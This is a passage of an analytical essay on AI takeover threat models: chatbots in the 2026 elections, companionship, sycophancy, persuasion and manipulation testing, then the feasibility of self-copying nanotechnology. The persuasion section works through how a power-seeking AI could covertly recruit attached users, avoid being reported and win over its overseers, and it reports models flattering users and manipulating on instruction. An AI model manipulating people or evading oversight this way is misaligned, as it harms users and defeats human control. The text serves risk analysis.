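The US midterm elections in November 2026 let researchers see how people use chatbots during a campaign. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that political questions made up 5 to 18% of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations. People asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for judgements, such as whom to vote for. Velez and colleagues cite lower figures from Anthropic. In the last week of September, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in ten thousand included a request for a voting recommendation.

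The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test of the answers voters might see. In the last days before the election, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races asked ChatGPT the same political questions through their own accounts, both with and without its memory of past conversations. Two AI models rated the answers for political slant. Answers were 0.1 standard deviations closer to the user's own party with memory on than with it off. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

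These results, which the project calls preliminary, suggest that ChatGPT leaned slightly towards what its users already believed. That might deepen political divisions, but an AI trying to move everyone in one direction wouldn't do it. None of this research measured whether chatbots changed anyone's vote. It's also unclear how many people they reached, because surveys put the share of adults who have used AI for election information between 8% and 40%, depending on the question. At 40%, the 0.4-point shift in the table would become 2 points.

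### Dependence, flattery and delusion

People who distrust a stranger's political arguments may still listen to a friend. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early paper on persuasion by AI, argued that AI systems that have relationships with their users could become much more persuasive, and could reach millions of people directly, without needing some people to persuade others.

Many people already have something like this relationship with an AI. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users (about 1.2 million people) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.07% (about 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures don't show that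 ChatGPT made anyone ill, since psychosis and mania are common enough that many of these people would have been ill anyway.

The evidence on cause and effect is weak. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have led to loneliness, loneliness may have led to heavy use, or both.

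Chatbots can win people's trust by flattering them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to praise almost anything users told it, including bad ideas and delusions. OpenAI said it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In a study of 11 models later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that the models approved of users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and became less willing to make up after a quarrel.

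Some of the harm has been severe. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion on the app Replika, and the chatbot encouraged him when he described his plan. Several families have sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

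There is no good evidence in any of these cases that the AI was pursuing a goal of its own. Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, and it agreed with him, as it tended to agree with everything. An AI seeking power would have to get people to do things they weren't already inclined to do, rather than go along with their wishes as a flattering AI does. The two behaviors may even conflict, because people may like a chatbot less when it argues with them.

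An AI could get round this by choosing people whose wishes already suit it. If one in a thousand of the 1.2 million attached users would take a serious risk for ChatGPT, that is 1,200 people. They would be scattered, most would be in no position to help, and some would be too unwell to be reliable, but an AI acting deliberately might need only a few.

In one small case, users' attachment to an AI model has already changed a company's behaviour. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who missed the old model protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Nobody had to organise the protests on the model's behalf. But such power is limited at present, since OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February despite further protests.

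### Winning over a few people

The political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert compared places where Adolf Hitler spoke between 1927 and 1933 with similar places where he didn't, and found that his speeches had almost no effect on the Nazi vote. The exception was the presidential run-off of 1932, which he lost after a very short and one-sided campaign. Their finding is evidence against a common argument for the danger of AI persuasion, which relies on examples of history's great persuaders. According to this argument, if Hitler could take over Germany by making speeches, it seems that an AI that speaks better could do the same.

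The Nazis won 33% of the vote in November 1932, fewer than in July. Hitler became chancellor two months later because Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, and a few others persuaded the elderly president, Paul von Hindenburg, to appoint him. They believed they could control him. This supports the worry that AI could persuade a few key people better than it supports the worry that AI could sway mass opinion. But Hitler already had a mass party and a private army, and without them nobody would have needed to make a deal with him.

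Cult leaders are a better example of personal control. More than 900 people died in 1978 at Jonestown, Jim Jones's settlement in Guyana, most of them after drinking poison on his orders. But Jones had spent more than twenty years building his church. He had also moved his followers to a remote jungle, cut them off from their relatives and surrounded them with armed guards, none of which an AI could do just by talking well.

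These cases show that human-level persuasion can sometimes lead to enormous power, but they don't show how often. We remember the few who succeeded and forget the thousands of equally gifted speakers who didn't. An AI could make up for low odds by running many copies of itself, each making its own attempt. But more copies wouldn't create more opportunities like Germany's in 1933, which depend on a political crisis.

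Copies would help more in looking for someone with access. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that its language model LaMDA was sentient and found it a lawyer. Nobody had designed LaMDA to recruit him, and it was far less capable than current models. Lemoine then told the press, which a plotting AI would not want, and Google fired him.

Yudkowsky tried to test this kind of persuasion by playing an imprisoned AI in a text chat and asking another player, who had promised to keep the AI locked up, to release it. He won three of five games but never published the conversations. The games show that determined people can change their minds in a couple of hours, but his opponents were volunteers who knew that no real AI would escape, and someone guarding a real one might not give in.

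An AI may find it harder to keep its attempts secret than to persuade someone. In an invented example, each approach has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance that the target reports it. After 100 approaches, the AI has a 63% chance of at least one recruit, but less than a 1% chance that nobody has reported it. If the chance of a report is 0.1% instead of 5%, the chance of staying secret rises to 90%. An AI would therefore gain a lot from knowing its targets well before asking them for anything, as a companion chatbot would.

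An AI could sometimes get people to act by impersonating someone they trust, without having to win them over. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues. Better identity checks would prevent much of this. Hackenburg and colleagues expect such checks to become stricter as AI improves, which would limit whom a very persuasive AI can reach.

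### How companies test for dangerous manipulation

AI companies disagree about whether manipulation belongs among the most severe risks. In 2024, OpenAI rated its model o1 a medium risk for persuasion. According to Chen and colleagues, the rating was based mainly on how persuasive raters thought the model's messages were. People are poor judges of how persuasive a message is. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its main safety framework and left it to its usage rules and other policies.

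By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't quantify a substantial change. It recommends only moderate security for such models because it expects the harm to develop fairly slowly and thinks society could defend itself.

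*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind the threshold. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India made decisions about public policy, money or health. Some discussed their decision with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. Its instructions were to use particular manipulative techniques in one version and not to deceive in another. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants could back their choice with a commitment in principle and then with money.

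Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people when told to, and changed both their beliefs and their behaviour. The results differed between topics and between countries, so a model that seems harmless in one setting may not be harmless in another. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it changed people's minds. When Google released the model, it concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

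That finding is a problem for cheaper tests without human participants. *CogManip* (2026), for example, ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios and had an AI judge score them for 15 manipulative strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models were rated the most manipulative, while GPT-5.4 was rated much less so despite being about as capable. This suggests that training can make a capable model less inclined to manipulate. But if how often a model tries to manipulate people is a poor guide to how well it succeeds, a model with a low score could still be good at it.

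Google's threshold also covers only misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. Its framework has a separate part for models that act against their developers' wishes, which tracks whether they could evade oversight. Neither part covers an AI that tries to win over the people who oversee it, and a test in which strangers talk to it briefly about their savings would reveal little about its ability to do that.

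## What kind of nanotechnology is meant, and how much of it exists?

Most nanotechnology has little to do with the third objection. Sunscreen makers use very fine particles, glass makers apply coatings a few molecules thick, and chip makers etch circuits tens of nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). These products count as nanotechnology because their parts are so small, but their makers don't control where each atom goes, and the products can't copy themselves.

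A technology's name is a poor guide to how precisely it can build. The start-up Atomic Machines has raised $250 million for a system called the Matter Compiler, which builds tiny machines directly from computer code. But Popa (2026), in *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*, reports that its smallest features are a few thousandths of a millimetre across, or roughly ten thousand atoms wide.

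The objection concerns atomically precise manufacturing by machines that can also copy themselves. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) distinguishes four things that people often confuse. A molecular machine is a molecule with moving parts that do something useful, an assembler guides molecules into chosen reactions, a factory coordinates many machines, and a self-replicator makes a working copy of itself. A machine can be any one of these without being the others. For example, a chip factory doesn't make chip factories. Three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for molecular machines such as tiny lifts and muscles, but those machines can't build copies of themselves, so they are weak evidence that anyone will soon make one that can.

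### Drexler's proposal

In 1981 Drexler suggested that if people learned to design proteins, they could use them to build machinery that holds reactive molecules in exact positions. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he called such a device an assembler. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, he expected assemblers to "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". He hoped they would transform medicine, industry and space travel, but warned that assemblers that could copy themselves would pose "basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

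*Nanosystems* (1992) gives the technical case. Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid or gas, where they collide at random, and choose conditions that make the desired reaction the most likely. Drexler instead proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would hold a reactive molecule, press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece until a bond formed, then pull away and collect the next molecule. Other reactions would be rare because the molecules would meet only in the chosen position.

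He calculated that such machines could perform about a million operations a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. Their small size would make this rate possible, because an arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, can swing back and forth a million times as often.

A nanofactory would combine vast numbers of these machines. The best-known plan comes from the Nanofactory Collaboration, a network of about 25 researchers that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in 2000. The Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that could sit on a desk and turn natural gas or acetylene into diamondoid products. The smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and larger ones would assemble the parts into components and then finished goods. To build one, engineers would need reliable mechanosynthesis, as well as a way to assemble the parts, millions of production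 lines running at once, and software to design it all. The Collaboration concentrated on mechanosynthesis because the others are of little use without it.

By 2004 Drexler was recommending desktop nanofactories over microscopic machines that copy themselves. A nanofactory could make another nanofactory, but only while someone supplied it with gas, electricity and cooling. The "diamondoid bacteria" of *AGI Ruin* are a harder design because each one has to fit manufacturing, power generation and chemical processing into a microscopic body. An AI might use a nanofactory to make these bacteria, but only after it had obtained the nanofactory.

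### Why people fear copying

Suppose a device weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kg, about as much as a bacterium, and the number of devices doubles every hour. A tonne is 10¹⁸ times as heavy. Since 2⁶⁰ is about 10¹⁸, one device would become a tonne of them after 60 doublings, or two and a half days. After 40 hours, the devices together would weigh only about a gram, so people might notice nothing until the last day.

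Starting with a thousand devices instead of one would save only ten hours. If the first device takes 20 years to develop, copying it would add a few days. Ordinary weapons need factories, workers and years of production after somebody has a working prototype, but with a self-copying device, building the prototype would be nearly all the work. The danger therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can build the first device, and then on whether its copies can find enough energy and raw material.

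Bacteria show how much the supplies matter. Some can double every 20 minutes, so a single cell could multiply into a tonne of bacteria in 20 hours. They never reach that mass because they run out of food, foul their surroundings or get eaten.

A machine that copied itself using air and sunlight would face similar limits. A cubic metre of air holds about a fifth of a gram of carbon, so a tonne of carbon machines would need all the carbon from a cube of air about 170 metres on each side. Extracting solid carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least as much energy as burning the carbon releases, about 33 million joules per kilogram. A device a thousandth of a millimetre across catches about a billionth of a watt in bright sunlight. With perfect efficiency it could collect the energy for one copy in half a minute, and with 1% efficiency in just under an hour. So the energy supply doesn't rule out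 hourly doubling in daylight, provided efficiency stays at about 1% or more. A tonne of such devices would cover a square kilometre if they lay side by side, and they would have to keep spreading to avoid shading one another.

As with Yudkowsky and Soares's pile of uranium, the growth would die out unless each device made, on average, more than one working copy before it broke. So the first device would have to be reliable as well as cleverly designed. If it were mostly carbon, it would contain about 50 billion atoms.

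### Drexler and Smalley

The most famous critic of Drexler's idea was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world", as the book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* records.

Smalley had two reasons, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". He argued that a machine has to control several neighbouring atoms at once to control a reaction, but its fingers are also made of atoms, so there isn't room for enough of them. He also argued that an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off. Both points are about mechanosynthesis, as the book notes, and neither shows that machines can't copy themselves.

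Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter, which became part of a four-letter exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), the magazine's introduction to the exchange, describes the central question as whether assemblers are physically possible. Drexler wrote that his machines had no such fingers. They would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to one another without help. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things, already carry out precise chemistry without fingers.

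This answers the first objection well but the second only partly. A tool that carries atoms to a surface also has to leave them there, which works only if their bond to the tool breaks before their bond to the surface. Somebody has to check this for every reaction.

Smalley then accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, which the Foresight Institute, co-founded by Drexler, treated as a concession. But he argued that enzymes work in water, and that biology can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. An assembler that uses water would therefore have the same limits as life, while one that doesn't would need a kind of chemistry that, in his view, chemists had failed to find for centuries. He also asked how an assembler would detect and replace damaged parts.

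Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, and other chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could do the work of a solvent. Chemists already make diamond and semiconductors from gases, without water. He said engineers would handle errors and breakdowns with computers and spare parts, as they do in ordinary factories.

In the last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He thought that probably very few reactions would work reliably, and that doing better would require a tool like an enzyme, which would need a liquid.

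Smalley's claim about liquids was his weakest. In a 2004 letter, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse it. But the question about the list was good, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations.

### The National Academies' verdict

The US Congress had meanwhile asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to judge whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. In self-assembly, parts jostle until they settle into place, as water molecules do when they form ice. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concludes that it works for materials and fairly simple devices but fails for complicated ones, because nothing corrects the mistakes. If each part has a one in a thousand chance of being misplaced, an object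 with 100 parts comes out perfect about 90% of the time, but one with 10,000 parts almost never does.

The committee also examined Drexler's more ambitious kind of manufacturing. It found that his arguments used accepted science but that experiments had not yet demonstrated many of the main ideas. Nobody could reliably predict how fast such systems would run, how many errors they would make or how much energy they would waste. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built without showing how to build it. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

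It compared Drexler's work to the Russian engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket. Tsiolkovsky was right, but Sputnik didn't fly until 1957. The comparison is a little generous to Drexler, because people are much less likely to remember visionary studies that came to nothing.

### What living cells prove

All living cells, including the algae that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, are molecular factories. They prove that molecular machines can build things and copy themselves, and they are the best evidence Drexler's supporters have. Zyvex Labs, a company that works on atomically precise manufacturing, describes bacteria as atomically precise and self-replicating "manufacturing plants". Inside bacteria, ribosomes read genetic instructions and build proteins, each adding up to about 20 amino acids a second. A bacterial ribosome has about 55 proteins and several strands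 of RNA, and it will assemble itself in a test tube under the right conditions.

But a ribosome does a much narrower job than an assembler would. It repeats essentially one reaction, joining the next amino acid to the end of a chain, using about 20 standard amino acids. The chain then folds into its three-dimensional shape by itself. The ribosome never puts an atom at an arbitrary place in a solid. Its products are soft and work in water, at mild temperatures, with constant repair.

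Cells therefore prove that self-copying molecular machines are possible in one family of materials, but not that stiff diamond machines could copy themselves in a vacuum or in open air. No known organism builds with diamond, but this isn't strong evidence that diamond machines are impossible, because evolution can only use designs it can reach by small steps.

Cells also suggest how much a self-copying machine has to contain. In 2016, Clyde Hutchison, Craig Venter and colleagues removed every gene they could from a bacterium while keeping it alive and able to divide at a reasonable speed. It still needed 473 genes, even in a broth that supplied many of its ingredients ready-made. The researchers didn't know what 149 of those genes did. A different design might be simpler, but nobody has demonstrated one.

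### Moving atoms one at a time

The experimental record begins with the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp needle about a nanometre above a surface and measures the small current that crosses the gap. The current changes with the distance, so the microscope can map individual atoms. The needle can also move atoms, and in 1989 Don Eigler at IBM used this to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel.

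Xenon barely sticks to anything, so sliding it around is much easier than making strong chemical bonds, and the letters would have fallen apart if warmed. Over the next 15 years, researchers learned to work with stronger bonds. Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois used a current from the needle to remove selected hydrogen atoms from silicon. In 2000, Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues carried out every step of a simple reaction on individual molecules. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface, and put others back, using only mechanical force.

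Meanwhile, the Nanofactory Collaboration did mostly computational work. In 2007 it finished a three-year study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools, which together should be enough to make diamond and more of the tools. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, explains the difficulty using one of the group's earlier designs, a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. The pair bonds to the surface easily, but the calculation showed that pulling it off again took less energy than releasing it from the tool. In simulations, the better version of the tool failed four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation it worked every time, which titotal thought surprising. The tools would also ruin one another if they touched, a serious problem for a factory with millions of them.

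Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, publicly criticised the idea in 2004, arguing that even the basic reaction was nearly impossible in practice. He still agreed to test it in a laboratory, with about $3 million of funding from 2008. He told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of the surface.

The team had practical problems with both its needles and its diamond surfaces. Needles often lose the atoms at their tip. On silicon, an experimenter can restore the tip by pressing it into the surface or applying a pulse of voltage. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the needle to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also much harder to prepare than silicon ones, which need little more than heating to 1,200 °C. Without a clear image, nobody could tell whether a reaction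 had worked. The team switched to silicon, where it used mechanical force to flip atoms back and forth, but it never deposited carbon on diamond.

By 2023 titotal considered diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead". Moriarty pointed out that in 33 years nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Enthusiasts had expected much faster progress. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and the Collaboration's timetable had commercial nanofactories arriving by 2030.

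### Mechanosynthesis in 2025 and 2026

The field was more active than it looked. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, Freitas and Merkle had continued working on it at Nanofactory Corporation, which a Canadian banknote printer bought in 2017 and which is now CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. The company's first important results appeared in 2025 and 2026.

CBN's main idea is to swap the roles of needle and surface, because experimenters rarely know how the atoms at the tip of an ordinary needle are arranged. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) replaced the needle with a flat-topped silicon probe and scattered tall molecules on the surface opposite. Each molecule acts as a needle that images the probe and can also react with it. Chemists design and make the molecules, so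 their structure is known exactly. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes these "molecular tools", which can donate or accept fragments above the surface, whereas earlier reactions of this kind on silicon had stayed flat.

Each tool has three legs that support a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves a highly reactive end. The operators line up this end with a chosen spot, turn off the voltage, push the two sides together in tiny steps and pull back. They then use a fresh molecule to take another image and see what happened.

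| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom from silicon | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair in the same way | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
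| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove one silicon atom with a different tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

The carbon results are the most important. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, covered the silicon with hydrogen, then removed two hydrogen atoms wherever they wanted to put carbon. Their largest pattern is an X made of nine pairs of atoms. The patterns lasted for days or weeks.

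These experiments help settle the argument between Drexler and Smalley. They show that precise reactions can work in a vacuum, without liquid or anything like an enzyme. Drexler had said that if a reaction gives the wrong product, chemists should change the conditions, and doing so helped here. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) placed the carbon correctly only about half the time on bare silicon, and the tool often tore out a silicon atom instead. Preparing the surface with hydrogen raised the success rate above 90%. To remove silicon deliberately, they made a tool with a stronger bond, mainly by replacing its germanium atom with carbon, and this tool never failed.

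But Smalley's list is still short. CBN has shown only a handful of reactions, all on silicon, and the calculations for diamond involve 65 sequences. The reactions are also hard to predict. When the tool pulls away, either of two bonds can break. Simple calculations put their strengths within about 1% of each other and suggested that the carbon was slightly more likely to stay on the tool. In practice, it nearly always stayed on the silicon.

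These experiments are still very far from a self-copying machine. The carbon experiments took place at 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero, though the silicon removal also worked at 77 K. Each operation used up a tool that chemists had made by ordinary methods. If the four carbon steps in the table are independent, the chance of getting all four right is about 70%. A device of 50 billion carbon atoms would take 25 billion such steps, so it would need an almost perfect process or a very good way to fix mistakes. CBN has made a start on repairs by removing stray silicon atoms. Even at one pair a second, a single tool would need about 800 years to place all the atoms. The first device would therefore have to be much smaller, or engineers would need many tools working in parallel and would have to make them without a self-copying machine.

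All these results come from one company, which wants to sell the technology and keeps its data private, so outsiders can't easily check them. Other groups are working on smaller parts of the problem. The US Department of Energy has backed a project to shape the tip of a probe by pulling off unwanted atoms one by one. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that moves individual molecules, so automation may help with the slow manual work.

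### The biological route

Drexler's original route through proteins has gone much further. In 2003, David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed and made a protein with a shape unknown in nature. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, whose AI system AlphaFold predicts how proteins fold. Researchers can now design proteins that bind to a chosen target or speed up some reactions. They can also modify natural proteins. The National Research Council describes a rotating motor protein that engineers changed so that adding zinc stops it and removing the zinc restarts it.

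DNA is easier to design with because its strands pair up by simple rules. In 2006, Paul Rothemund folded a long strand of viral DNA into stars and smiling faces about 100 nanometres wide, using roughly 200 short strands as staples. Researchers have since used this method, called DNA origami, to make boxes, flasks and moving arms. According to titotal, one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice, and a British team built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and puts it down elsewhere when the acidity of the liquid changes.

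These structures are precise in that every copy has nearly the same atoms in the same order. But they bend and wobble, and most position their cargo only to within nanometres, while mechanosynthesis needs precision to a small fraction of a nanometre. They also usually work in water, which would instantly react with exposed tools like CBN's.

In 2003, Drexler proposed proceeding in stages. Engineers would use self-assembly to build simple machines in liquid, use those to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then build stiffer machines with more control. The plan is sensible and resembles the one in *AGI Ruin*, where proteins make the first factory. But titotal doubts that the early stages would help much with the later ones. A floppy protein arm would hold a reactive tool less well than a computer-controlled microscope does, and it wouldn't stop two tools from sticking together.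 Nobody has yet used a protein or DNA machine to build a diamondoid part.

Researchers have made artificial structures that copy themselves in a limited sense. In 2017, Xiaojin He, Paul Chaikin and colleagues at New York University reported small rafts of folded DNA that acted as templates for more rafts. Their number doubled with each cycle of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light, and passed seven million after 24 cycles. But the rafts only lined up and joined pieces that the team had made and added to the tube, and the copying stopped when the pieces ran out.

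## Could an AI slightly better than humans design it quickly?

After about forty years of work on Drexler's idea, the best anyone has done is to place a few small patterns of carbon atoms on silicon. An AI that was better at design could speed this up enormously if progress was slow mainly because researchers lacked good enough designs. But if they mainly needed more experiments, the AI would still have to wait for the results.

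### The argument that it is mostly thinking

Yudkowsky and Soares think the main obstacle is design. Their argument, which is brief in *AGI Ruin* and much longer in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has four steps:

1. Physics allows machines with much stronger bonds than the ones that hold proteins in shape.
2. Proteins can serve as the first tools for building such machines.
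3. Commercial laboratories make biological molecules to order, so an AI needs no laboratory of its own.
4. A good enough mind needs few experiments to get the design right.

On the first step, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the forces that keep a protein folded are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. They think evolution kept to weak materials because small random changes to them are more likely to produce something useful, and that engineers don't have this restriction. As an example of what engineers might do, they give Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or corundum pressure vessel a thousandth of a millimetre wide. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells, enough for someone to hold their breath for four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares add that building one is "another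 matter entirely".

In an exchange with Yudkowsky, titotal objected that this makes proteins sound flimsier than they are. Strong bonds run along a protein's whole chain, and the weak forces mostly hold the folds in place. Flexibility is also useful, because enzymes work by changing shape. It is also unclear how many easy improvements evolution missed. Yudkowsky and Soares say freely rotating wheels have evolved only three times, but *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* lists several more rotating parts in cells, including some that unwind DNA, and argues that rotation is rare because it is seldom useful. These objections don't refute the first step, since diamond is much stronger than protein.

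The second step is weaker. Ribosomes make only proteins, but living things use proteins to make harder materials, such as bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that genes could almost certainly encode tiny tools that move individual atoms. They think evolution never found such tools because half a manipulator arm is useless. Bone is poor evidence for such tools, because the proteins that help it form don't put each atom in a chosen place.

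Companies do sell custom DNA and proteins, as described in the third step, but somebody still has to test whether the molecules an AI orders do what it predicted.

So most of the argument depends on the fourth step. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but the supplement's page on experiments lists many ways to wait less. A better thinker might find the answer in old data, choose a quicker test, run many rough tests at once, or build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. The engineers of the first GPS satellites did something like the last of these when they programmed in two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The page also cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods.

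These examples show that good researchers can save time, but not that they can save nearly all of it. The Human Genome Project finished early, but it still took thirteen of its planned fifteen years. Einstein found a new law of physics from very little data, whereas designing nanotechnology means working out what the laws we already know imply for a machine with billions of atoms.

### Could "grey goo" work at all?

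"Grey goo" is a popular name for self-copying machines that spread out of control and consume everything living. Some sceptics who know chemistry think it is unlikely, whoever designs it, because its requirements conflict with each other.

Building diamond at ordinary temperatures takes molecular fragments so reactive that they would attack water, air and any enzyme, so the work has to happen in a vacuum. But a machine the size of a bacterium has to keep taking in raw materials, and each delivery would let in some gas. Without liquid inside, its parts would also tend to stick together. A machine that worked in water could use enzymes, but at room temperature these shake and bend too much to put an atom in an exact position. If the machine had a diamond shell, it also couldn't easily remove atoms from the shell in order to divide. On this view, a machine that solved all these problems would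 need so much of a cell's chemistry that its mechanical arms would add nothing.

Defenders reply that the sceptics take each problem separately and assume one way of solving it, while a good design might avoid several at once. For example, it could use electricity instead of energy-carrying molecules, so that power could cross into a vacuum without a leak. It could also leave the copying to something like living cells and use dry machinery only for parts that cells can't make.

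CBN's experiments count against the sceptics on one point, since they achieved precise reactions without enzymes or liquid. But they needed a large, extremely cold vacuum chamber, which a microscopic machine couldn't carry around. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger against the free-living "diamondoid bacteria" of *AGI Ruin* than against a nanofactory on a desk. It also doesn't apply to engineered organisms, which may be the more realistic danger because biology already works, but which are a different technology with different limits.

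### What can a computer predict?

If an AI could calculate exactly what any arrangement of atoms would do, it could test designs on a computer and build only the one that worked. The equation for this, the Schrödinger equation, is a century old, but solving it exactly is impossible for all but the smallest systems, because a computer has to keep track of every combination of positions the electrons could have.

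Suppose the computer divides space into a grid with K points in each direction. One electron then has K³ possible positions, and N electrons have K^(3N) combinations of positions. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total. With only 10 grid points in each direction, those electrons have 10⁸⁴ combinations of positions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each additional electron multiplies that number by a thousand.

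Physicists therefore use approximations, and titotal has compared two common ones. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons for the quicker method and with the fourth power for the more accurate one. The table gives rough times on a machine with 128 processor cores.

| Electrons | Quicker method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
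| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the slower, more accurate method has errors. One test is calculating a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons can't have, which determines things like the colour of an LED. The quicker method is often wrong by a factor of two. The best version of the slower method is still 8% off for diamond, one of the simplest materials.

Mechanosynthesis depends on which of two bonds breaks, and small errors in calculating their energies can matter a great deal. The odds depend exponentially on the energy difference between the two outcomes, so at room temperature an error of 0.1 electronvolts, about 3% of the strength of a carbon–carbon bond, changes the odds by a factor of nearly 50. A tool predicted to work 98% of the time might work only half the time. CBN's simple calculations gave the wrong answer in a case like this, where the two outcomes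 were close in energy.

But a designer doesn't have to predict everything. A reaction depends mostly on the atoms nearby, so the designer doesn't need to simulate the whole machine at once. Machine learning can also imitate slow calculations with far less computation, although it reproduces their errors. Most importantly, a designer can choose reactions that strongly favour the intended outcome. If that outcome is favoured by 0.5 electronvolts, an error of 0.1 still leaves it millions of times more likely than the wrong one. A reader of *Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, similarly argues that an AI could use only proteins whose behaviour is easy to predict, even if the resulting machine had many more parts.

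So the computing power needed for exact calculation doesn't rule out designing nanotechnology, but it makes a complicated machine unlikely to work the first time. The designer would have to find a wide margin of safety at every step, including steps nobody has ever observed.

### How errors add up

Small error rates compound over many steps, as they do in self-assembly. Suppose a machine takes 1,000 steps to build and a mistake at any step ruins it. If each step works 99.9% of the time, the build succeeds about 37% of the time. If each step works 99% of the time, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. CBN's best rate for placing carbon pairs was about 97%.

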